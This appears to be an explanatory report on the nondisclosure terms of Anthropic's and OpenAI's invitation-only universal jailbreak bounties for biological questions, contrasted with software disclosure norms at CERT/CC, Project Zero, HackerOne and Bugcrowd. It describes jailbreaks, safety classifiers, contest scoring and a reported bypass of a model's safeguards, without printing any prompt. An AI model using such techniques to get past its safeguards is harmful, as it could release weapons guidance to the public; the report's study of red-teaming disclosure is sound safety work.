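# Confidentiality terms and publication limits in AI jailbreak bounty programs

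## How invitation-only jailbreak bounties work

Companies that build large language models use safeguards to block some kinds of output, such as help with a biological weapon. They train the model to refuse these requests and add further defences around it, including classifiers, which are separate models that screen what a user types and what the main model writes back. A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to produce output its developer has tried to block. Some jailbreaks are narrow and work on one question but fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests.

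In a bug bounty program, a company pays outsiders for reports of flaws that meet its rules. Software companies commonly run these programs through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which handle the reports and payments. OpenAI (2023), the company behind ChatGPT, opened its first bounty on Bugcrowd in April 2023 and offered from $200 for a minor finding to $20,000 for an exceptional one. That program was public, but the bounties for universal jailbreaks at OpenAI and at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are open only to people the company has invited or accepted. Everyone who joins these private programs must sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which they promise not to reveal specified information.

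### From application to payment

The fullest public account of such a program is Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a help page dated 16 March 2026. A would-be participant starts with an application form. Anthropic reviews the forms as they come in and lists no qualifications on the page, though for its 2024 program it wanted experienced AI security researchers or people who had already shown that they could find jailbreaks. OpenAI has published more about its own vetting. For OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) applicants gave a name, an affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan, and the company also sent invitations to "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers". (Red-teamers attack a system with its owner's permission in order to find its weaknesses.)

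An accepted applicant receives an invitation on HackerOne and must sign the NDA to join. OpenAI also has applicants sign before they enter the testing environment, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*. Anthropic's participants must then open an account on the Claude Console, the company's site for developers, with the email alias that HackerOne gives them. They get free use of a special model name, for authorized testing only, that connects to Anthropic's most advanced publicly available model and the classifiers that protect it.

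Accepted researchers then receive the question set, a list of harmful biological questions that Anthropic shares with no one else. The list gives a company a way to score whether a jailbreak is universal. In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the announcement of its 2024 bounty, Anthropic called a jailbreak universal if it got the model to answer "a defined number of specific harmful questions". OpenAI set a stricter standard in its 2025 and early 2026 contests, where a single prompt, not reworded for each question, had to get every question answered from a clean chat, meaning a conversation with nothing in it beforehand.

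Participants in Anthropic's program can submit a report through HackerOne at any time. Anthropic grades the model's answers for detail and accuracy against an unpublished internal rubric, then sets the award on a sliding scale of up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak. A participant who gets past the classifiers can therefore still earn little if the model's answers lack detail or are wrong. Anthropic also decides which jailbreaks count as novel, which is hard for participants to judge because they are not allowed to tell outsiders about their findings and Anthropic keeps the overall record.

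### Rewards and scope since 2024

Anthropic already had an invitation-only bounty on HackerOne for safety problems in its released models when it announced one for universal jailbreaks on 8 August 2024. Participants would test an unreleased safety system, and the harms in scope were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that the company wanted repeatable flaws that could consistently draw out a variety of bad outputs. Applications closed after eight days.

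In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) opened a second program to test unreleased safeguards, this time a new version of its Constitutional Classifiers. These classifiers follow a written list of principles about what the model may and may not discuss. Participants attacked them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and cyberattacks were no longer in scope. Anthropic wanted the results for its ASL-3 standard, a set of stricter protections that its safety policy calls for once models become capable enough. The program began with researchers from the 2024 round and ended on 18 May. Four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new program that tested the classifiers on Claude Opus 4, and it began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and public forums.

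The present program appears to be that successor. It has no end date and now covers only biological threats. Participants now mostly attack safeguards already in public use, though Anthropic occasionally runs a targeted round on classifiers it hopes to launch. The maximum reward for one jailbreak has risen by $10,000 with each published set of terms.

OpenAI came to this later, starting with contests. The first opened on 17 July 2025 and covered ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for the user. The contest had ten biological and chemical questions. The main prize would go to the first person to clear all ten with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to clear them with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the format for a new model, with applications from 25 August and testing from 16 September. It also required that the winning prompt not set off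 OpenAI's moderation.

OpenAI's third contest, described in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), opened to applicants on 23 April 2026. Participants faced five questions instead of ten and could test GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, the company's coding application. OpenAI no longer listed a prize for teams with several prompts. heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* lists the same terms.

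On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 contest into an ongoing private program and doubled the main reward. GPT-5.5 stayed in scope until 27 July, after which only GPT-5.6 counted. The same terms were still online on 29 October and named GPT-5.6 as the model in scope (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had promised to tell "our researchers" about later scope changes, so participants may know of changes that the public notice does not show.

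| Terms announced | Developer | System tested | Task for the full award | Top award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Unreleased safeguards | A set number of harmful questions, CBRN and cyber | $15,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Universal jailbreak on CBRN topics | $25,000 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Ten questions, one prompt | $25,000 |
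| August–September 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | Ten questions, one prompt, no moderation triggered | $25,000 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Live classifiers on its most advanced model | Detailed answers to a set of biological questions | $35,000 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Five questions, one prompt, no moderation triggered | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Universal jailbreak of a fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

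The two companies have also differed over who gets paid. Anthropic offers its award for each novel universal jailbreak. In its three contests, OpenAI reserved the main prize for the first universal jailbreak, and anyone who later found a different, equally good one could receive only a smaller award at the company's discretion. OpenAI dropped the word "first" in July 2026 but did not promise to pay every finder.

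OpenAI raised its bounties again on 2 November 2026, this time for software flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports base awards of up to $30,000 for critical vulnerabilities in core products and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, before bonuses. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click, for which the payment would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. That is about the same as the biology program's $50,000 award for a universal jailbreak, which seems unchanged, though neither article mentions jailbreaks or that program.

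### Why public bounties rarely pay for jailbreaks

A researcher who has found a jailbreak and does not want to sign an NDA has few other places to be paid for it. OpenAI's public security bounty on Bugcrowd excludes jailbreaks and safety bypasses unless they also have a security impact on one of its services that OpenAI can verify. OpenAI's rationale is that model safety problems are not discrete bugs that engineers can fix directly. It asks people to report them through a web form, without payment. In "very limited cases", it may reward academic research on model safety submitted as papers.

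In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems specific to AI, such as text planted by an attacker that takes control of a user's AI agent. Jailbreaks are also out of scope there, and OpenAI refers people who have them to its private biology campaigns. It will consider other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to harm and have a discrete fix. Tom Quinn, of the news site Digit, reported that the public program pays at most $7,500, less than a sixth of what the private program offers.

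Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its public security bounty, under a May 2026 policy that asks people to report them by email. However, in 2026 it opened a HackerOne channel for cyber jailbreaks in its Fable 5 model, which it announced along with a scale for rating their severity. Security researcher Chema Alonso calls this channel a bug bounty in *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (El lado del mal, 2026), but he doesn't give a reward amount, and it is unclear whether Anthropic pays for reports.

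Google has given the longest explanation for excluding jailbreaks from its bug bounty program, in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who uses it, which makes the harm to other users hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to tell when two jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so complete mitigation may be infeasible.

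These objections to paying for jailbreaks are fair in general, but they have much less force against the private programs at OpenAI and Anthropic. The company can measure severity with its question set, the demand for universality removes most of the trivial variants, and a short list of participants keeps the volume of reports down. The point about the user's own session fits biological weapons badly, since the people at risk are not the ones typing. Google itself planned to fund jailbreak research through targeted grants, which would also go to people the company chose.

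Few other developers offered even a private route. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as having a bounty for universal jailbreaks. It noted that Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security issues, and found nothing to list for DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. OpenAI opened its first biology contest that month.

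The best evidence for the industry as a whole comes from the University of Edinburgh. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) listed 264 AI vendors from the product categories of Gartner, a market research firm. They searched websites' standard security files, bounty platforms and search engines for each vendor's rules on reporting flaws, and found 168 policies, 48 of which mentioned AI vulnerabilities. They sorted the relevant passages of those 48 by theme. Two of the researchers separately coded a sample of 100 passages and largely agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also traced how the policies had changed since 2018.

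The researchers found no reporting channel for 96 (36%) of the 264 vendors. About 40% ran a bug bounty, and another 16% had a vulnerability disclosure program, which accepts reports of flaws but need not pay for them. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaking, and three of them made it eligible. Unauthorized data access was in scope in all nine mentions, and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model, was in scope in nine of ten. Vendors that excluded some kind of AI flaw most often said that it had no demonstrable impact or that the model was behaving as expected.

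Eleven is a small number. One of the three vendors that accept jailbreaks is probably Anthropic, since Piao and colleagues describe that vendor's position in wording close to Anthropic's 2024 announcement. If so, there are even fewer open, paid routes.

Piao and colleagues' study, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, also classes 46 vendors as proactive, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive. Of the restrictive vendors, 96 have no reporting channel and only seven refuse AI reports outright. Google and OpenAI both count as proactive, although they keep jailbreaks out of their public bounties. The researchers worked from published policies, so they could not tell whether silent vendors sometimes pay for jailbreaks anyway. They also could not measure the private bounties that ten vendors ran, because only invited researchers could see the scope of those programs.

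## What the nondisclosure agreements forbid

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published the NDA that its participants sign. The public knows the terms only from a short list on Anthropic's help page and a sentence or two in OpenAI's notices. These summaries may leave out definitions, exceptions and time limits, so any reading of them is provisional.

### The published wording

Anthropic lets participants tell the public that the program exists and that they take part in it. They need the company's express permission to disclose anything else, including jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities, the question set, details of the classifiers and other safeguards, information about the models under test, the identity of other participants, and "any other information related to the Program". The rule covers all vulnerabilities, "even resolved ones", and Anthropic gives no date on which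 the restriction ends.

Taken literally, this goes further than Anthropic can have meant. A participant who reported a jailbreak she found on social media, as the program allows, would need permission to discuss it, while everyone else who had read the post would not. Confidentiality agreements usually exempt information that is already public. Anthropic's may too, but its help page does not mention an exemption.

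OpenAI has published much less. When it opened its ChatGPT agent contest in July 2025, it told applicants that "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA". (A completion is a model's reply to a prompt.) It used the same sentence for GPT-5 that September and for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In the 2025 contests, an applicant's collaborators also had to sign. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not say what participants remain free to discuss or how they could ask for permission.

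That sentence is missing from the July 2026 notice, in which OpenAI says only that accepted applicants "will sign a NDA". OpenAI also replaced its GPT-5.5 notice with the new text at the same web address, so the older wording no longer appears there. The omission is weak evidence that the terms became looser, because OpenAI may have shortened the notice without changing the contract. People who had applied under the April terms did not need to reapply, so the agreement they signed then may still apply to them.

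### What the secrecy protects

The case for secrecy is strongest for the model's answers. Every winning entry includes a set of them, and the detailed, accurate answers that earn the most from Anthropic are also the most harmful to leak. Such answers are an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. A developer can retrain a classifier to block the prompt, but that doesn't remove instructions someone has already posted.

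Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave make a detailed case against the present NDAs in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), but they too would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release.

Redacted answers are harder to judge. A participant who blacked out the dangerous steps could still prove to a sceptical outsider that the model had answered, but she would have to know which steps are dangerous. OpenAI invites people with experience in red-teaming or security as well as in biology, and someone good at getting past classifiers may not recognise the one detail that a weapon-maker lacks. A reviewer with the right training could check the redaction first. That is a good reason to require participants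 to ask permission, though it does not explain why a company would refuse.

The questions need protection mainly because they are a test. Someone who saw them beforehand could tune a prompt to them alone, and passing the test would no longer show that the jailbreak was universal. After a leak, the company would have to write new questions and could no longer compare later results with earlier ones. The questions are probably hazardous too, if experts chose them to mark the points where a would-be attacker needs help. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether OpenAI's challenge became easier when it shrank to five questions. OpenAI could have told them this without publishing the questions.

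Publishing the jailbreak itself before a fix is dangerous because copying it may take very little skill. A stranger could paste in the kind of prompt that wins OpenAI's contests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, which suggests that some people would use a published prompt to do harm.

Anthropic has built this concern into its draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. The scale adds up scores for how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker can get hold of it, which Anthropic calls discoverability. A public technique gets the full score for discoverability, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero, so two jailbreaks with identical effects can receive different ratings. Anthropic wrote the scale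 for cyberattacks, but the same reasoning applies to biology. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system in November 2026 that also counts how easy a jailbreak is to deploy.

Some organizations that publish their findings first keep them private for a time. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, preserves its freedom to publish research on flaws, but Transluce treats universal jailbreaks as one of the few safeguard weaknesses it should report to the developer before going public.

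What should happen after a fix is less obvious, partly because fixes are rarely complete. In June 2026 the US government banned Anthropic's Fable 5 model for two weeks after researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. A few attempts may still get through, and an attacker with the exact technique could keep trying. The technique may also work on other companies' unpatched models. Anthropic's draft scale also allows for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability and will take a long time to fix. These are sound reasons to keep a full prompt confidential long after the company calls the problem resolved.

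A participant in Anthropic's program needs permission to mention a universal jailbreak even after the company has fixed it, just as she would to publish the prompt. Yet an attacker learns almost nothing from hearing that someone found one in March and the company fixed it in April. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has already admitted it is "probably impossible" to make a model fully robust to jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple public techniques.

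Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that in practice the NDAs protect the labs' reputations more than they protect the public. The published wording is broad enough to have that effect, but the size of the effect depends on how often participants request and receive permission. Neither company appears to have published those numbers.

Secrecy about the safeguards is easier to justify in some rounds than in others. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes the May 2025 round, which tested unreleased classifiers. A leak about where they failed would have let attackers prepare before launch. Participants also received detailed instructions and feedback, which could reveal things about the system that no customer can see. Secrecy is harder to justify in the present program, because any paying user could find out much of what participants know about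 the live model.

Anthropic has been open about some of its classifiers. For Fable 5, it published a list of the cyber requests it wants its classifiers to stop, sorted into four categories from prohibited to benign, and explained that it deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a safety margin. It evidently sees little danger in describing what a classifier should block, as opposed to where it fails. The bounty's published terms do not make that distinction and cover all "details about the classifiers."

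Anthropic gives no reason for protecting the identity of other participants. One plausible reason is that they may know working ways around the safeguards against biological weapons, which would give criminals a motive to bribe them or break into their computers. Participants may still name themselves, so the choice is left to the person at risk, and outsiders lose little by not having the list.

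The remaining category is exchanges between a participant and the company, such as the reasons for rejecting a report, the size of an award and the time the company took to reply. OpenAI's word "communications" covers these, and so does Anthropic's catch-all. Some of them need protection, since a message explaining why an answer scored badly could tell an attacker what a better answer would contain. Publishing most of the rest could only embarrass the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention Hacker News users who complained that participants in the GPT-5.5 bounty have no recourse if OpenAI rejects their submissions. Under the published terms, participants also couldn't make their exchanges with OpenAI about a rejection public.

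Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that many less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities that Amazon researchers reported Fable 5 finding, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. This is Anthropic's own assessment of a report that hurt it, but if it is right, a borderline case in June cost the company two weeks of sales of its most powerful generally available model. A developer could fairly argue that half-understood findings do damage out of proportion to the risk, and that it should be able to check a claim before anyone repeats it. The episode also shows how much a developer may have at stake when it decides whether to let a participant speak.

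There is still a good argument for making participants ask before disclosing anything. Individually harmless facts, such as the type of weakness, the model version and the week of the fix, might together be enough for a skilled attacker to work out the technique. If participants decided for themselves what was safe, secrecy would depend on the most careless of them. A duty to ask leaves the decision to people who can see all the reports, though those people would not have to work for the company whose safeguards had failed.

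Anthropic has not applied the same terms to cyber jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, people who use its HackerOne channel for Fable 5 get no payment but sign no NDA, and they may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. They think government pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk. Pressure probably mattered, but the fields also differ. Software makers can patch the flaws that a jailbroken model finds, and Anthropic argues that defenders gain more from responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities than attackers do. Nobody can protect a population against a pathogen in the same way. That justifies stricter rules for the model's answers on biology, but it is a much weaker reason for stricter rules on disclosing that a classifier failed and that the company repaired it.

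### One finding under both sets of terms

In a hypothetical case, a participant finds a universal jailbreak and submits it to the developer. She then tries the same prompt on a rival company's model, through her own ordinary account, and it works there too. The table shows what the published terms would let her do next without asking permission. The OpenAI column is based on the sentence that the company used until April 2026.

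| What she wants to do | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Say that she took part | Permitted: "Your participation as a selected participant" | Unclear: participation is not one of the "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" |
| Name the general class of weakness | Barred: "Any other information related to the Program" | Barred: "findings" |
| Publish a redacted output | Barred: "Any other information related to the Program" | Barred: "completions" |
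| Warn the rival | Unclear: "Any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities", with nothing about other companies' models | Unclear: "findings", with nothing about other companies' models |
| Tell a government body | Barred: "outside of the Program" | Barred: "All prompts, completions, findings", with no exception for authorities |
| Write it up after a fix | Barred: "even resolved ones" | Unclear: "findings", with nothing on whether a fix ends the duty |

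If she had only OpenAI's July 2026 notice to go by, every cell in the OpenAI column would be "unclear". Anything marked "barred" in the Anthropic column would become "permitted" if Anthropic expressly allowed it. OpenAI could also waive the terms of its contract, but it has not told applicants how to request a waiver.

The answers about government bodies are based only on the published wording, and the law may protect some reports to authorities regardless of the contract. Governments may also learn of the jailbreak from the company. The Decoder reports that after the Fable 5 ban, Anthropic promised to quickly share the jailbreaks it discovers with its US government partners. The participant could not check whether it had done so, and a government outside that arrangement might not be told.

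The hardest question in the table is whether a researcher may warn a rival developer that her jailbreak also works on its model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who criticize the NDAs, write near the start of their essay that the agreements prevent disclosure to other developers indefinitely, but later call such disclosure "legally ambiguous". The answer depends on what the NDA covers. If it covers the jailbreak itself, she may not send the prompt to anyone, whichever model it works on. If it covers only what she learned in the program, she has a fair claim to be free to warn the rival, because she learned about the rival's model on her own.

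Neither company has published an answer. Anthropic's phrase "any jailbreaks" is not limited to jailbreaks of Claude. Read literally, it would require a participant to get Anthropic's permission before reporting a jailbreak of a rival's model that she had never tried on Claude. Anthropic can hardly have intended that, but its help page gives no narrower limit. It might also matter whether a participant first found the jailbreak on Claude or on the rival's model.

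Someone who belongs to both programs might find one prompt that defeats both Claude and GPT-5.6. Each company wants her to report it, but on a strict reading, her report to OpenAI reveals a jailbreak that she promised Anthropic to keep confidential, and her report to Anthropic reveals a finding covered by OpenAI's NDA. Neither company seems likely to enforce its terms against her for this, but she would be relying on their goodwill. She also couldn't publicly ask other participants what they had done, since Anthropic does not let her name them.

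A developer has reasons to want control over such warnings. Each additional recipient of a working prompt could leak it, and the rival may not handle the warning well. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, at the address the company gives for model issues. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply. A developer might reasonably prefer to pass on the warning itself, and members of the Frontier Model Forum have an agreement for sharing such information. But if her developer does not use the agreement, or the rival has not joined the forum, the rival's model may keep answering the same questions for anyone who finds the prompt.

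In the May 2026 policy for its public security bounty, Anthropic tells researchers that they are free to report similar vulnerabilities to other organizations, and that "we will never attempt to restrict such disclosures". That policy excludes jailbreaks, so it does not cover participants in the biology program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic gives the same freedom to people who submit cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5. A similar statement on the biology program's page would make clear that its participants have this freedom too.

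## How software bug bounties handle publication

Software researchers were arguing over how long to keep a flaw secret more than twenty years before anyone offered money for a universal jailbreak. Most now practise coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a fix or an agreed period. The researcher waits so that the vendor (the company or project responsible for the product) can repair the flaw before attackers learn the details, and the vendor accepts that the flaw will become public, including any embarrassing parts.

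This bargain does not depend on payment. *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026) cites a survey by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration in which 92% of researchers reported using some form of coordinated disclosure. Most did not expect a reward, but 70% expected regular updates. Those who went public instead often did so because communication with the vendor had broken down.

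### From private report to public advisory

Vendors can follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 29147. The current edition is ISO (2018), which the International Organization for Standardization confirmed in 2024 and now plans to revise. Under the European version, ISO (2020), the vendor first writes a policy and sets up a channel for reports. When a report arrives, the vendor acknowledges it, checks that the flaw is real and develops a fix, keeping in touch with the reporter. It then releases the fix with an advisory that tells users which products have the flaw, how serious it is and what to do. The last stage is follow-up after the release.

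Before the release, both sides may observe an embargo, a period of silence with a known end. ISO lists a disclosure timeline as an optional part of a vendor's policy and cautions that no fixed process can suit every case. Organizations that find flaws or relay reports set the best-known time limits.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University acts as a go-between for researchers and vendors. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October that year it would publish every flaw 45 days after it was reported, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets that limit, but CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a standard or a core part of an operating system. It also declines to publish some reports. Its public notes credit reporters unless they prefer otherwise,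 and can include a statement from a vendor that disagrees.

Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for unknown flaws, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch under its *90+30 policy*. If a vendor meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch comes out, so that users have time to install it. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes on day 90, although it may grant a 14-day extension if a patch is about to come out. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has only seven days. Google as a whole also uses a 90-day deadline.

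### What a deadline does to a slow vendor

If publication needs the vendor's consent, a vendor that does nothing keeps the flaw secret, but under a disclosure deadline the flaw becomes public anyway, perhaps before customers have a patch.

Google Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers adopted deadlines after more than a decade of letting vendors choose the disclosure date. Many fixes had taken more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. The team calls that older arrangement "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". Others use the term more broadly. The security firm Trail of Bits, for example, commits itself to coordinated disclosure in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* but sets the same 90+30 deadline as Project Zero.

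By July 2025, Google's Project Zero had counted 2,131 flaws under its 90-day policy and published 95 of them without a patch. Since February 2015, when extensions became available, vendors had fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the following two weeks. About one flaw in eight was patched only in the extra time, which suggests that vendors timed their work to the deadline. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years. These are Google's own figures, with no comparison group. Some vendors may have sped up partly by delaying fixes for flaws reported by other researchers, since Project Zero understands that some put its reports ahead of those without a deadline.

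Publishing an unpatched flaw can help attackers. Project Zero argues that the harm is small because attackers often find the same flaws independently, and because a typical report describes only one of the several flaws needed to break into a device. An attacker skilled enough to find the rest could probably have broken in without the report. This reasoning depends on the flaw being hard to use, so it would not justify publishing instructions that anyone could copy.

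The deadline also gives vendors a reason to look carefully before they dismiss a report. If a vendor tells Project Zero that it will not fix something, the team makes the report public, reasoning that a bug with no security importance needs no secrecy.

Google had extended its strict disclosure deadlines in 10 of 2,103 cases, most famously for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors that stayed under embargo for 216 days. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* recommends delaying publication when a vendor is making progress in good faith or when a flaw threatens critical infrastructure, and publishing early when the vendor fails to respond or denies that the flaw exists. It also warns that any embargo can fail, because someone outside the agreement may find the same flaw and exploit or publish it.

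Project Zero and CERT/CC disagree about what outsiders should hear before a flaw's details are published. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would try publishing the vendor, product, report date and deadline within about a week of each report, to alert companies that build the vendor's components into their own products and would need to pass on the fix. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) was still receiving updates on 3 November 2026, when it listed flaws in Apple's macOS frameworks with a deadline in January 2027. CERT/CC advises against such hints because, in its experience, a skilled person who knows that a particular feature has a flaw can find it. The disagreement is partly about how much detail to give, since "macOS frameworks" covers a great deal of code and an attacker would learn much more from the name of a single feature.

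Coordination between researchers and vendors sometimes fails altogether. In May 2026, Simpson reports, a researcher called Nightmare Eclipse published several unpatched Windows flaws with code for exploiting them, saying that Microsoft had already received and mishandled the reports. Microsoft said that the researcher had acted outside proper coordination and was enabling crime, and it raised the possibility of involving law enforcement. It later said it would not pursue people for security research. The two sides dispute what happened beforehand. CERT/CC gives this kind of breakdown as a reason to publish on a schedule, because researchers without a responsible route to publication often feel that they must go public to force a vendor to act.

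### How bounty platforms replaced deadlines with consent

A company that pays for reports through a platform usually gets more control over publication. Many programs use a consent clause, which forbids publication until the company agrees and sets no date after which researchers can publish without its agreement.

HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, keeps every new report private. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, last revised on 27 July 2026, either side can ask to publish once the report is closed. The outcome depends on which of three settings the company has chosen. With the default setting, a report that the company marks as resolved becomes public within 30 days unless one side objects. With "mutual agreement", the company must approve. With "disabled", the researcher may ask, but the report stays private if the company refuses or ignores the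 request. The company's program policy overrides these rules where they conflict.

As a last resort, HackerOne lets a researcher publish if a company ignores a formal request to publish for 180 days and the researcher has followed up at least every 30 days, unless the program's policy forbids it. This deadline is much weaker than CERT/CC's. It applies only when the company doesn't respond, so a company that refuses can keep the report private indefinitely. Researchers can also request publication only for closed reports, so on a literal reading a company could keep the 180 days from starting by leaving a report open.

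HackerOne's older rules, the *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* of July 2019, gave researchers more freedom to publish. A researcher could publish after 180 days if the company was "unable or unwilling" to provide a timeline, which would seem to cover a refusal. The 30-day default also applied to all closed reports. Now a report that the company has closed as a duplicate or as not applicable can be published only if both sides agree. A company that dismisses a report can therefore stop its publication, whereas at Project Zero a vendor's refusal to fix a bug leads to publication.

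Private programs are stricter still. HackerOne applies "strict non-disclosure by default" to them and tells researchers who intend to publish not to join. In 2019 it suggested that these researchers either report directly to the company's security team or use HackerOne's disclosure assistance. Those who reported directly could lose the program's safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated rules. HackerOne has since removed both suggestions from the text. Even when a company agrees to disclose a report from a private program, HackerOne shows it only to other researchers in that program.

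Bugcrowd, which OpenAI uses for its public bounties, also lets companies set the terms. Under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, a program's own brief takes priority over the platform's rules. If the brief has no disclosure policy or is ambiguous, Bugcrowd expects researchers not to publish at any time. It offers coordinated disclosure, but according to binreaper's *The Disclosure Gap*, a comparison of five platforms' terms as of March 2026, the company can deny a request and has no deadline for answering it.

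*The Disclosure Gap* is by an anonymous bounty hunter who has an interest in looser terms, but it quotes the platforms' own documents at length. It reports that Intigriti requires approval from both the company and the platform for publication, and that YesWeHack has no procedure for requesting it. Only Zerocopter sets an end date for confidentiality, five years after the agreement ends. Bugcrowd penalizes leaks, giving two points for revealing that a private program exists and four for disclosing a submission without permission. Four points bring a temporary suspension, and five or more bring a ban.

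| Rules | Can the vendor block publication? | What happens if the vendor never answers? |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | No, but it can negotiate the date | CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days |
| Google Project Zero | No | The team publishes after 90 days |
| HackerOne, default setting | Yes, by objecting | A resolved report becomes public within 30 days |
| HackerOne, mutual agreement | Yes | The researcher may publish after 180 days, if the program's policy allows |
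| HackerOne, disabled | Yes | The report stays private |
| Bugcrowd, coordinated option | Yes | The report stays private, with no deadline |
| Bugcrowd, nondisclosure | Yes | The report stays private |

These rules let companies refuse publication but do not show how often they do. binreaper wants the platforms to publish how many reports vendors suppress and how many vendors block disclosure. Private programs are also hard to count because some researchers risk a penalty for mentioning that one exists. Piao and colleagues found private bounties at ten of the 264 AI vendors they studied, but the true number is probably higher.

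### The Zoom case and the dispute over bought silence

In March 2019, security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh told the video-conferencing company Zoom about three flaws in its Mac application. The worst let an attacker switch on a user's camera and microphone remotely. Another left a small web server running on the computer after the user had removed Zoom. According to ProPrivacy's opinion article *Zoom's handling of vulnerability disclosure highlights the dark side*, Leitschuh gave Zoom 90 days before he would publish and suggested a temporary repair for the camera flaw. Shortly before the deadline, Zoom showed him its proposed fix, which he said attackers could easily get around. When the 90 days ran out, Zoom put his temporary repair in place and he published his findings.

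Zoom had offered him a bounty on condition that he sign an NDA, and he refused. Zoom acknowledged that he turned down the money because of "non-disclosure terms". It did not mention that, according to ProPrivacy, the terms would have kept him silent even after Zoom had properly patched the flaws.

Zoom at first played down the camera flaw and decided not to change how the application worked. After a public backlash, it agreed to remove the web server, and its chief executive, Eric Yuan, admitted that "we misjudged the situation". ProPrivacy concludes that permanent silence would have left Zoom with no incentive to fix anything, which goes too far because Zoom still had to worry about attackers finding the flaws themselves. But the order of events suggests that publicity got users a better fix than private negotiation had, and the bounty would have prevented that publicity.

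The following year CSO, a security magazine, investigated whether bounty platforms were selling researchers' silence. According to the extracts in Schneier on Security's *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence* (2020), several experts, including Katie Moussouris, formerly HackerOne's chief policy officer, called the platforms' effect on disclosure a "perversion". Robert Graham of Errata Security said that the more companies restrict bounties with NDAs, "the more they become about marketing rather than security". Leitschuh complained that the platforms did not hold companies to a 90-day deadline and seemed to be "trying to buy researcher silence".

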